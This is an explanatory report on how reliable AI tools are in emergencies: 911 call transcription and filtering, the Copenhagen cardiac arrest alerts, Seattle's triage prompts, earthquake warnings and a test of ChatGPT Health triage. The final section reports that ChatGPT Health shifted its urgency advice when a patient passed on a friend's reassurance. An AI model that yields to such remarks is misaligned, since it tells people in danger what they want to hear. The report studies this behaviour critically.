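# Reliability and manipulation of AI systems in emergencies

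## Automated tools in emergencies and how their reliability is measured

Emergency services, hospitals, weather forecasters and transport companies increasingly use software that learns from data. This software transcribes and sorts emergency calls, answers medical questions, helps forecast dangerous storms and drives cars without a human driver. Its reliability, meaning how consistently it does its job under stated conditions, can be high on an ordinary day but much lower on the day of an earthquake. People can also deliberately interfere with the software by feeding it false inputs or passing off false outputs as genuine.

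An emergency is a situation in which serious harm is near, there is little time to decide, and a wrong decision may be irreversible. Examples include a stroke, a house fire, and a flash flood that gives a town half an hour's notice. Emergencies are rare compared with routine events, look different from ordinary conditions, and often bring many requests for help at once. Each of these features strains an automated tool in a different way.

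### Why emergencies strain automated tools

Serious emergencies are rare, which limits what a model can learn about them. A call centre may log thousands of noise complaints and minor collisions for every birth that goes wrong, so the developer has few examples of the serious case for training or testing. Rarity also means that even a good tool will raise many false alerts for each true one, as the arithmetic in the table below shows.

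Under pressure, the people responsible for checking an AI tool have less time to do it and are less able to catch its mistakes. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians and reviewed earlier experiments on decisions under pressure. People who had little time to look at a case before seeing an AI suggestion relied on the suggestion more. In a simulated cardiac case, stressed paramedics still carried out their well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance declined.

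How much harm an AI error does depends heavily on where the AI is used, and some harm cannot be undone. Karl Fasold, who directs the New Orleans emergency call centre, told Axios that someone could die if AI made an error on the 911 line (*No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls*, 2026). His agency will readily put AI on the city's 311 line for non-urgent questions, since "if it messes up, it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience".

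Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it handles in use. Emergency calls can produce it because callers whisper, shout, switch languages mid-sentence or phone from a moving car. *AI Special Project Final Report* (Gizikis and Lonergan, 2024) describes tests of several AI tools that the European Emergency Number Association ran with emergency call centres in 2024. The Basque centre ran 25 simulated calls through a transcription tool, which recorded vehicle makes and numbers well but lost large parts of the conversation on hands-free calls from a vehicle. The Czech centre made about 70 test calls and found sentences in the transcripts that nobody had spoken, particularly when people talked fast. Background noise made no noticeable difference in those tests, though the callers did not use a loudspeaker. All the calls at both centres were simulated,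 and frightened callers are probably harder to transcribe than testers.

One motorway crash can bring hundreds of calls in a few minutes, and a storm or a blackout can bring thousands. Such surges add to the load and also make errors less independent. On a normal day a tool's mistakes are scattered, and staff can handle them one at a time. When a single event puts every copy of the same software into the same unfamiliar conditions, all the copies may fail together. Engineers call this common-cause failure, a term that also covers an event that disables a tool and its backup at once.

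### Four kinds of tool

It helps to sort the tools by what they do, because that determines who is in a position to notice a mistake.

Some tools alert a person. An overview of AI for emergency centres by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes live transcription that picks out keywords in a call and shows the call-taker a written alert. CISA expects this to shorten response times. Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested alerts for cardiac arrest in a randomised trial. Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical 911 calls since 2023, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

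Other tools advise a person, who still makes the decision. OpenEvidence, which Hou and colleagues list among the systems relevant to ambulance work, answers clinicians' questions based on the medical literature. Health chatbots offer similar help to patients, who usually have less knowledge to judge it.

A third group of tools informs the public directly. New Orleans is preparing an AI agent for its 311 line, where about half the callers only want information. Arlington County, Virginia, has already automated its handling of some storm-related calls. When people ask about towed cars, its system texts them a link to a public portal. *Use of AI for Non Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, a report on the county's call centre, records over 4,000 fewer non-emergency calls between June and December 2023 than in the same months of 2022.

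Finally, some tools act alone. The driverless taxi is the clearest example, since nobody in the car is there to take over. To a lesser extent, call centres also use automated systems that resolve some calls alone. In Monterey County, California, one such system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker, according to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) report *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

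A dispatcher can overrule a bad alert and a paramedic can disregard bad advice, but this protection works only if their trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the tool is in the situation at hand. When a tool acts alone, the protection has to come from its design, chiefly from how narrowly designers define its task and what it does when a case falls outside that task.

### Adoption in 911 centres and the case for it

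A survey of 740 emergency communications professionals found that 42% of US 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, *Survey*, December 2026). The respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

The 42% groups centres that are only considering the software with centres that run it on live calls. An earlier industry survey, reported in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, suggests that actual use can be much smaller. Among centres that had already adopted AI, a quarter used it for real-time transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting virtual assistants or automated triage, the sorting of calls by urgency. The same article also gives a figure of 42%, but for the share of centres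 that did not use AI and were interested in it. EMS1, a trade news site, put the share of centres with automated call screening at only 4%. Growth has still been fast, since in October 2023 Route Fifty's *AI bots are helping 911 dispatchers with their workload* found fewer than a dozen localities, in seven states, that were using or testing the technology.

Emergency call centres want these tools mostly because they cannot answer the phone quickly enough. NTIA counts more than 240 million 911 calls a year in the United States. *New Survey of Emergency Communications Center Personnel Offers Insight* (U.S. Fire Administration, 2023) reports that in a 2023 survey with 841 responses, 82% of centres said they were short of staff. One of the survey's two publishers, Carbyne, sells software to such centres and so has a commercial interest in the result, but there is other evidence of the shortage.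 *America's 911 System Is Facing Its Own Emergency* (Duncan, 2026) describes a woman in Oakland, California, who started bleeding heavily a few weeks after giving birth. She and her husband dialled 911 repeatedly on two phones, and nobody answered.

For a caller in that position, the alternative to an imperfect tool may be an unanswered phone. According to EMS1, the same staff answer emergency and non-emergency calls at 79% of centres, so each routine call that software handles can free a person for an urgent one. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) credits AI with cutting the non-emergency calls that reach staff by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and by 36% on average in Monterey County. These figures measure workload and do not show that urgent callers got help sooner or that more of them survived, although both are plausible where waiting for an answer is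 the main delay.

Translation is the other main reason emergency centres are interested in these tools. Waiting for an interpreter takes time, and tourism has brought the Czech and Andalusian centres a growing number of callers who do not speak the local language. A regional dispatch centre in Massachusetts chose a system with multilingual support for its non-emergency line in August 2026, Firehouse reported in *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). The European pilots suggest some caution about using such systems on the emergency line. The Andalusian centre found the translations too literal and weak on emergency vocabulary, and background noise slowed the replies too much for fluid conversation.

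### The New Orleans crash filter

New Orleans has one of the longest-running uses of AI on an actual 911 line, though its use is very narrow. Fasold's agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), often had surges of calls during rush hour. When the district and Carbyne looked into them, they found that hundreds of people were calling about the same crash. Someone calling about a heart attack had to wait behind them because call-takers couldn't tell the calls apart before answering.

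The tool answers a call only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already on record. An automated voice names the location and asks whether the caller is phoning about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. If the caller answers "yes", the voice says that the centre knows about the crash and asks anyone who was involved or has more to report to stay on the line. Others may hang up. The centre logs and records the call in either case. The district has worked this way since the autumn of 2023, according to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026).

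The district wrote that explanation because the public had read false reports about its use of AI. In the summer of 2026 the Shreveport Times published *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), whose headline continued "instead of a human". The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek published similar versions, and worried residents called the mayor's office and city council members. The paper's parent company agreed to corrections on August 10, and the paper apologised the next day. The new headline included the phrase "limited AI use", according to OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026). False stories like this can cause harm if they make people hesitate to call 911.

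Fasold estimates that the filter saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day, at an agency that is about 40% short of full staffing. The district says that its compliance team has audited the tool heavily, but its public explanation gives no count of calls that went wrong. During the truck attack on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025, the AI agent answered the first two calls before passing them to a person, and the incident was treated as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds, Fasold said in Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. Under the rule the district now describes, the first calls about a new event should reach the agent only if an earlier crash nearby was already on record. Either there was such a crash, or the tool did not follow that rule at the time. The handover to a human worked quickly, but the episode shows how a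 system can initially treat an attack as the ordinary event it most resembles.

### Measuring accuracy

To judge whether a tool is safe, a centre needs to count the tool's missed emergencies and false alerts separately. The hours a tool saves do not measure its safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a centre receives 1,000 calls, of which 20 are real emergencies, and a tool flags the calls it rates as urgent.

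| | Real emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool flags the call | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Tool does not flag the call | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the tool detects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are real, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four alerts are false despite the high specificity, because the 49 harmless calls that the tool flags outnumber all 20 emergencies. If only two calls in 1,000 were emergencies, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 3% of the alerts would be real.

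Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, as with the four emergencies the tool leaves unflagged, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent, as with the 49 false alerts. People calculate over-triage rates in two ways. The 49 false alerts are 5% of all non-emergencies but 75% of all flagged calls, and trauma services commonly use the second measure. Many triage scales also have more than two levels, so a single under-triage rate can group a patient who should have gone to hospital but was told to see a doctor the next day with one who was told to stay at home.

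Overall accuracy is the share of all calls that the tool sorts correctly, here 947 in 1,000, or 94.7%. A tool that never flagged anything would score 98%, because it would be right about all 980 harmless calls, but it would miss every emergency. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a tool can find rare events.

Sensitivity is also an average, so it can hide failures in the same way. Of the 20 emergencies, 15 might be typical ones, in which the caller describes the problem in the expected words, and five might be unusual, such as a caller who cannot speak freely or a heart attack without chest pain. A tool that catches all 15 typical cases and one unusual case has a sensitivity of 80% overall but only 20% on the unusual cases, which may be the ones a busy call-taker would also miss. Results can differ just as much between languages. The transcription tool in the Czech pilot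 received top marks for Spanish and Portuguese and the lowest for Czech, so a Czech centre could have learned almost nothing from the average score about how well the tool would work for its own calls.

Averages over time have the same weakness. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for just under nine hours a year. Those hours may harm nobody if they are spread over quiet nights, but a service that fails under heavy load will be down during a storm, when many people need it at once.

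The remedy is to report results separately for severe and unusual cases, but these are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. With 16 detections in 20 emergencies, the usual 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 58% to 92%. With one detection in five, it runs from about 4% to 62%, which is too wide to distinguish a nearly useless tool from a fair one. The Basque pilot had 25 calls and the Andalusian pilot had ten. Tests of that size can reveal a gross fault, such as the lost hands-free conversations, but they cannot establish how often a tool will fail in severe or unusual cases.

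## Alerts for rare events: false alarms, missed events and ignored warnings

Most detectors calculate a probability and issue an alert only if it passes a preset threshold. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested such a detector on emergency calls in Copenhagen. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient's best chance is a bystander who starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) within minutes. Callers often don't recognise a cardiac arrest, so the dispatcher has to identify it and talk them through CPR. During the call, the software recalculates the probability of an arrest every second, using everything said so far. Once the probability passes the threshold, a warning can appear on the dispatcher's screen.

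Lowering the threshold catches more cardiac arrests but also flags more harmless calls. Reducing both missed arrests and false alarms requires a better model or better audio. Because the model checks every second, a harmless call has many chances to exceed the threshold, so developers have to set it by testing on whole calls.

### Why most alerts for a rare event are false

The software processed 169,049 calls during the study, and 1,110 of them concerned an arrest that the Danish registry later confirmed, a prevalence of 0.66%, or about one call in 152. Sensitivity was 85.0% and specificity was 97.4%.

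A true alert requires an arrest that the software detects, which has a probability of sensitivity × prevalence. A false alert requires a call without an arrest that the software flags anyway, which has a probability of (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value (PPV) by dividing the probability of a true alert by the probability of any alert:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

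PPV = (0.850 × 0.0066) ÷ [(0.850 × 0.0066) + (0.026 × 0.9934)] ≈ 17.8%

The system correctly flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 calls involving arrests, or about 944, and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366. More than four in five alerts were therefore false.

Such an alert is still quite informative. Before the alert, the odds of an arrest are about 1 to 151. An alert is about 33 times as likely in an arrest as in another call (0.850 ÷ 0.026), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 4.6. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.4% for half the alerts to be correct.

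The dispatchers recognised 77.5% of the cardiac arrests, with a specificity of 99.6%, and were right about 55.8% of the calls they treated as arrests. The software found more arrests than they did but raised many more false alarms. It also gave no alert in about 167 arrests, where the dispatcher had only the conversation to go on.

### The Copenhagen trial

The trial measured whether dispatchers acted on the alerts, because higher sensitivity helps patients only if they do. It ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The software flagged 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of them. The alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen in 2,581 calls, while in the other 2,661 the software recorded it without showing it. A dispatcher who saw no alert could not tell whether the software had hidden one or found nothing. The people who reviewed the recordings and analysed the results did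 not know which group each call was in.

Dispatchers were free to ignore an alert. If they heeded it, the protocol told them to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

After randomisation, the researchers excluded 4,588 calls (87.5% of the total), of which 4,283 were false alerts. The rest included repeat calls about the same incident, requests from the police and cases in which someone had started CPR before phoning. Large exclusions after randomisation can bias a trial, because the groups may no longer be comparable. The risk from excluding false alerts is small here, because the trial measured how often dispatchers recognised real arrests, and showing an alert could not change whether the patient's heart had stopped. However, the main comparison does not show how false alerts affected the dispatchers or the calls themselves.

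That left 654 real arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) | P value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |
| Mean time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | .82 |

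None of these differences was statistically significant. The software crossed its threshold about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest. Dispatchers still took 20 seconds to recognise the arrest after an alert they could see, compared with 22 seconds when the alert was hidden.

The trial is weaker evidence against the alerts than it first appears. The counts above give an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition, from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.8. The researchers planned for a gain of 10 points and aimed for 712 calls. But dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points.

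The dispatchers' success rate was that high because the trial included only calls that the software had flagged, which excluded the cardiac arrests it missed. In many of the included arrests, the caller probably described the symptoms clearly enough for both the software and the dispatcher to recognize the arrest, so alerts could add little.

Blomberg and colleagues note that dispatchers may also have learned from alerts in earlier calls and become better at spotting cardiac arrests without them, which would shrink the difference between the groups. They also say in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

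The software was also often not running. Copenhagen received 226,130 calls during the study, but the software processed only 74.7% of them because its servers were too small. The researchers found that the downtime was spread randomly across the day, so it should not have distorted the comparison between groups, but it did reduce the protection callers got. If the software detects 85.0% of arrests when it is running, and it is running for 74.7% of calls, it would flag about 63% of all arrests, a smaller share than the dispatchers recognised by themselves.

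Later research on stroke calls suggests that a model can sometimes miss fewer emergencies than call-takers do while also raising fewer false alarms. Wenstrup and colleagues (2023), in *A Retrospective Study on Machine Learning-Assisted Stroke Recognition for Medical Helpline Calls*, trained software on Copenhagen calls from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on calls from 2021. Call-takers had identified 52.7% of the strokes, and 17.1% of the calls they flagged as strokes were correct. The software's figures were 63.0% and 24.9%. But it worked on recordings, and no call-taker saw its output. The cardiac arrest software had also performed well on recordings before its trial, with a sensitivity of 84.1%, and it was almost exactly as accurate on live calls. The trial still did not show the expected benefit, because dispatchers' behaviour barely changed.

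### Whether ignoring the alerts was reasonable

Whether to follow an alert depends on how likely it is to be real and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, M the harm from missing an arrest and F the harm from a needless full response. Following the alert is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means that M must be more than (1 − p) ÷ p times as large as F. With p at 17.8%, M must be more than 82.2 ÷ 17.8, or about 4.6, times as large as F. Few people would say that a missed cardiac arrest matters less than five needless ambulance trips, so by this test the dispatchers should have followed every alert.

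But this calculation attributes to the software arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway and vehicles that they sent anyway. A more useful measure is how many decisions the alerts would have changed. Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 of the arrests in the group with visible alerts and 32 in the control group, so heeding every alert would have led them to recognise 54 more. Of the 4,283 calls with false alerts, 1,519 had received less than a full cardiac arrest response, and heeding every alert would have upgraded all of them.

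Each additional arrest recognised therefore came with about 28 extra full responses. When an alert called for more than the dispatcher had decided to do, it was right only about 3.4% of the time (54 out of 1,573), so a dispatcher who had heard no sign of an arrest on the call had good reason to doubt it.

The service as a whole might still judge the extra responses worthwhile. The 1,519 extra responses over 16 months come to about three a day in a region of 1.8 million people, or 2.7% more ambulances sent with lights and sirens. Dispatchers would have recognised one more arrest about every nine days. They would also have recognised the other arrests in the alert group about 20 seconds sooner, which the ratio of 28 to 1 does not count. But recognising an arrest does not guarantee survival, and each needless response can delay help for someone else when few vehicles are free. The extra responses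 therefore look acceptable if a service has spare ambulances, but much less so if it is already running out.

Changing how dispatchers respond to an alert could avoid much of this dilemma. The Copenhagen protocol called for an immediate full response, so following a false alarm meant sending help unnecessarily. If dispatchers instead asked again whether the patient was awake and breathing normally, a false alarm would take up only a few seconds. The trial did not test this, and repeating the question could annoy or confuse a frightened caller, but such a short check might be worthwhile even when an alert has only a 3.4% chance of being right.

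### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two responses to an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on without checking when it is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance, so operators who have seen many of them respond slowly to the next alarm. Missed events should reduce reliance, so operators watch the raw information more closely.

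In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system faults. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. It weakened both compliance (responding when the aid raises an alarm) and reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent), whereas the miss-prone aid seemed to affect only reliance. People who see repeated false alarms may conclude that the whole system is poor and stop trusting it even when it is silent.

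People also tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and most responded to about the same percentage. This is usually a poor strategy. If people can't tell true alarms from false ones, and missing a real event is far worse than responding to a false alarm, the best policy is to respond to every alarm. Matching makes sense only for someone who can tell which alarms are more likely to be real, as a dispatcher listening to the call often can.

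The "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a true alarm because of earlier false ones, is harder to find among experienced professionals. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens et al., 2009) examined nearly 500 alerts from actual air traffic control, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. Almost half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore the true ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on radar, so they can quickly check an alert and understand why it sounded, whereas a dispatcher has no display of a patient's heartbeat to check an alert against.

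The public has even less information to check a warning against. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different false alarm records. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, the expected number of deaths was 12% to 29% higher. The study controlled for several of the other differences between areas that could affect casualties, but it cannot prove that false alarms caused the extra deaths.

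Low credibility and short training are more likely explanations for the Copenhagen result than alert fatigue. Fatigue is unlikely because the entire centre received only about five alerts a day, so each dispatcher saw one only occasionally. Hou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which emergency staff often disregarded tools that they found cumbersome or did not trust. Health professionals were more willing to adopt a tool if they could compare its output with their own expertise. Blomberg and colleagues recommend improving specificity, which would make the alerts more credible.

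If a system gives few false alarms, its users may start to treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong, which is a form of automation bias. Dispatchers would then be more likely to overlook the 167 or so cardiac arrests that the Copenhagen software missed.

### Seattle's prompts for less urgent calls

Seattle's fire department uses software from Corti, the Danish company behind the cardiac arrest detector, to identify callers who may not need an ambulance right away. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that the software monitors every medical 911 call. When it detects a suitable one, it recommends that the dispatcher transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas run by American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor.

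The department began working with Corti before the pandemic, when the company tested its detection of cardiac arrest on Seattle calls. The two signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019. At first the department used the AI only to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions on completed calls. Live prompts began in December 2023, and only for the nurse line. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, has said the next step is to use the system for more serious calls as well.

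This change of purpose makes false alerts more dangerous. The worst direct result of a false alert from the Copenhagen software was a needless emergency response. If the Seattle software wrongly prompts a transfer and the dispatcher agrees, someone in an emergency may have to wait for help. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 95% of its prompts were correct. Following them all would do more good than harm only if a wrong transfer did less than 19 times as much harm as a correct transfer did good. The harm could easily exceed that for someone having a heart attack that the caller described vaguely. A prompt to send less help therefore needs a much higher predictive value than a prompt to send more.

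The department has not published enough for outsiders to calculate that value. In a Corti news release, Sayre credited the software with a 50% rise in transfers, which the department later corrected to 32%. The rise means that the prompts probably influenced dispatchers, unlike in Copenhagen, but it does not show that the right callers were transferred. Sayre had also hoped that dispatchers would use the nurse line more consistently with one another, but they did not. The department told Beekman that it had no figures to share on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers.

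The way Seattle runs the nurse line makes mistakes harder to find. In 2022 the city exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from its response-time standards and stopped tracking how long patients waited for them. That year Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer, although she called 911 again several times. She died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate that the contractor settled in 2026. The AI played no part in her call, which came more than a year before the live prompts began. Her case still shows what can happen after a wrong transfer, and the city cannot know how often it happens without records of waiting times.

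The software may also work less well for some callers. In a 2019 memo, a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department that using AI on medical calls could bias life-or-death decisions. She recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but the recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). EMS1 says the memo warned about accents, disabilities and race, and reports that experts want the department to suspend the software until it completes a public evaluation.

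If speech software mishears a caller who has a strong accent or a speech impairment, it may lose the words that point to danger. A system that looks for emergencies can then miss an alert, and one that looks for minor problems can make a serious call seem suitable for the nurse line. To find out whether this happens, the department would need to measure wrong transfers separately for each group of callers. The test could equally show that the prompts treat callers more evenly than hurried dispatchers do, which would be a strong argument for keeping them.

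The department's main reply is that people make the decisions. Assistant chief Chris Lombard said that dispatchers have the final say and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, and that the department had taken a conservative approach. Fire chief Harold Scoggins repeated the point to a city council committee in September, according to *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026). Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the program.

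Leaving the decision to a dispatcher is a safeguard, but how well it works depends on how often dispatchers reject wrong prompts. The Copenhagen trial measured how dispatchers responded to alerts by having the software withhold some at random. Seattle could also withhold some of its transfer prompts at random, then track what happened to the patients.

For more than two years, callers did not know that the software was analyzing their calls, and the city held no public review. Lombard said in June that the department would be open about its use of AI from then on. A later trial of Corti's note-taking app, which ambulance crews use at the scene, suggests some change. According to Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews tell patients about the app beforehand, and patients can refuse it. The assessment does not cover the prompts on 911 calls, where the possible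 harm is greater.

### Earthquake warnings

Earthquake alerts involve the same trade-off, but with only seconds to decide. An early warning system detects the first, weaker waves near the source and sends an alert meant to reach people farther away before the strong shaking does. Waiting for more data gives a better estimate of the earthquake's size but leaves less warning time.

Google's Android system detects these waves with the motion sensors in ordinary phones. It sends two kinds of alert. "Be Aware" is a normal notification for light shaking, while "Take Action" fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even on a silenced phone. The system chooses between them based on the estimated strength of the shaking, so an underestimate can turn an urgent warning into an easily missed notification.

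That happened on 6 February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey at 4:17 in the morning, while most people were asleep. The system first estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 releases more than 20,000 times the energy of one of 4.9. The BBC reported in July 2025 that the system sent only 469 Take Action alerts, although about ten million people were close enough to need one. Some could have had up to 35 seconds of warning. About half a million people received the weaker alert instead. The system also underestimated a second large earthquake later that day, sending 8,158 Take Action alerts and nearly four million weaker ones.

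Google's researchers described the failure in *Global Earthquake Detection and Warning Using Android Phones* (Allen and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. When they reran the first earthquake through a revised algorithm, the system produced ten million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts, so the phones had collected enough information for a much better warning. The rerun is weaker evidence of how the system would perform in the next great earthquake, because the researchers revised the algorithm knowing what had gone wrong in this one.

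The same article reports that the system had sent alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024, and only three were false. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and an unrelated mass notification caused the third by making many phones vibrate at once. That false alarm rate is impressively low, but the Turkish earthquake counts as a success by this measure because the system detected it and sent alerts. Counting events also gives a minor tremor the same weight as a disaster that killed more than 50,000 people.

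The opposite error occurred in the United States on 4 December 2025. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's early warning system, sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. Phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. The Survey cancelled the alert and removed the event from its website.

Most people who received the alert suffered only a fright and perhaps a few seconds under a table, which is a reason to accept false alarms. Minson and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, found that shaking varies so much from place to place that missed alerts are common even when a system has the correct magnitude and location. They concluded that people who can tolerate false alerts do best with a threshold well below the level of shaking that causes damage. A hospital that would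 have to interrupt surgery, or a factory that would lose a day's production, has reason to set its threshold higher.

It is less certain how many false earthquake alerts the public will tolerate. The tornado research suggests that repeated errors can lead to deaths later, but a false alarm that officials cancel and explain within minutes may damage trust less than one they leave unexplained. The Turkish case is a reason not to solve this problem by making alerts very rare, because the system there sent urgent alerts to hardly anyone.

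## Errors on the most severe cases: medical triage and extreme weather

Google's system detected the 2023 earthquake in Turkey but greatly underestimated its magnitude. Health chatbots and weather models can also detect a problem but underestimate its severity.

### Why accuracy can fall at the extremes

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error across the training examples. If only one example in a thousand is severe, getting the severe ones right hardly changes the total, so the model mainly learns to handle ordinary cases. A case more severe than anything in the training data is an extreme form of distribution shift, and the model may have no similar example to go by.

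The rarity of extreme cases also pulls predictions toward the middle of a scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the people who consult a chatbot need a doctor within two days and 5% need an emergency department now. A patient describes symptoms that are three times as common in the emergency group as in the two-day group. The odds that the patient belongs in the emergency group rather than the two-day group are then 3 × 5 to 30, or one to two. A model that picks the more likely category will answer "within two days" and be wrong in a third of such cases. That answer is a reasonable guess but poor triage, because at these odds going to hospital is the better choice whenever a missed emergency does more than twice as much harm as a needless visit.

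Urgency can also depend on how a case is developing. Early in a severe asthma attack, a patient breathes fast and exhales more carbon dioxide than usual, which lowers the level in the blood. As the breathing muscles tire, the level climbs back through the normal range. A slightly high reading looks mild on its own, but it can mean the patient's breathing is starting to fail. A model that categorizes a case by its present symptoms can miss this danger because it overlooks how the readings are changing.

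### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it in 960 trials, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether someone else had offered an opinion about the symptoms.

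ChatGPT Health had to assign each vignette one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers, accepting only one level for half the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half. On the vignettes with only one correct level, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct responses |
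|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health's errors on the mildest cases sent people to a doctor unnecessarily, though never to an emergency department. Its errors on emergencies were more dangerous. In 33 of the 64 responses, it under-triaged the patient, each time advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

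These emergencies involved only two conditions. One was an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat and turns the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer, ChatGPT Health correctly described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then gave reasons not to worry, such as the patient still being able to speak in full sentences. In some of the ketoacidosis cases, it named the condition correctly but still advised treatment outside hospital, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

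The model never under-triaged in a further 128 responses about other emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a tear in the aorta and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it identifies classic emergencies but fails when urgency depends on how the illness progresses, though two conditions are too few to establish that. The team also ran the textbook cases more than two weeks after the main test, possibly on a different version of the product, according to the article's published *Peer Review File* (2026).

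One reviewer attributed the errors at both ends of the scale to a shortage of extreme cases in the training data. This is plausible, but the test could not confirm or rule it out. Stroke and anaphylaxis are also extreme cases, and medical texts describe both at length, so a model may have seen many examples of them but few of a slowly worsening asthma attack.

Other people's opinions could also change the advice. In half the conditions, the patient passed on a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the borderline vignettes, where the physicians had accepted two levels, such remarks raised the share of answers that moved to another level from 3.3% to 13.3%. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) in a statistical model that accounts for differences between vignettes, and about 4.5 in the raw counts.

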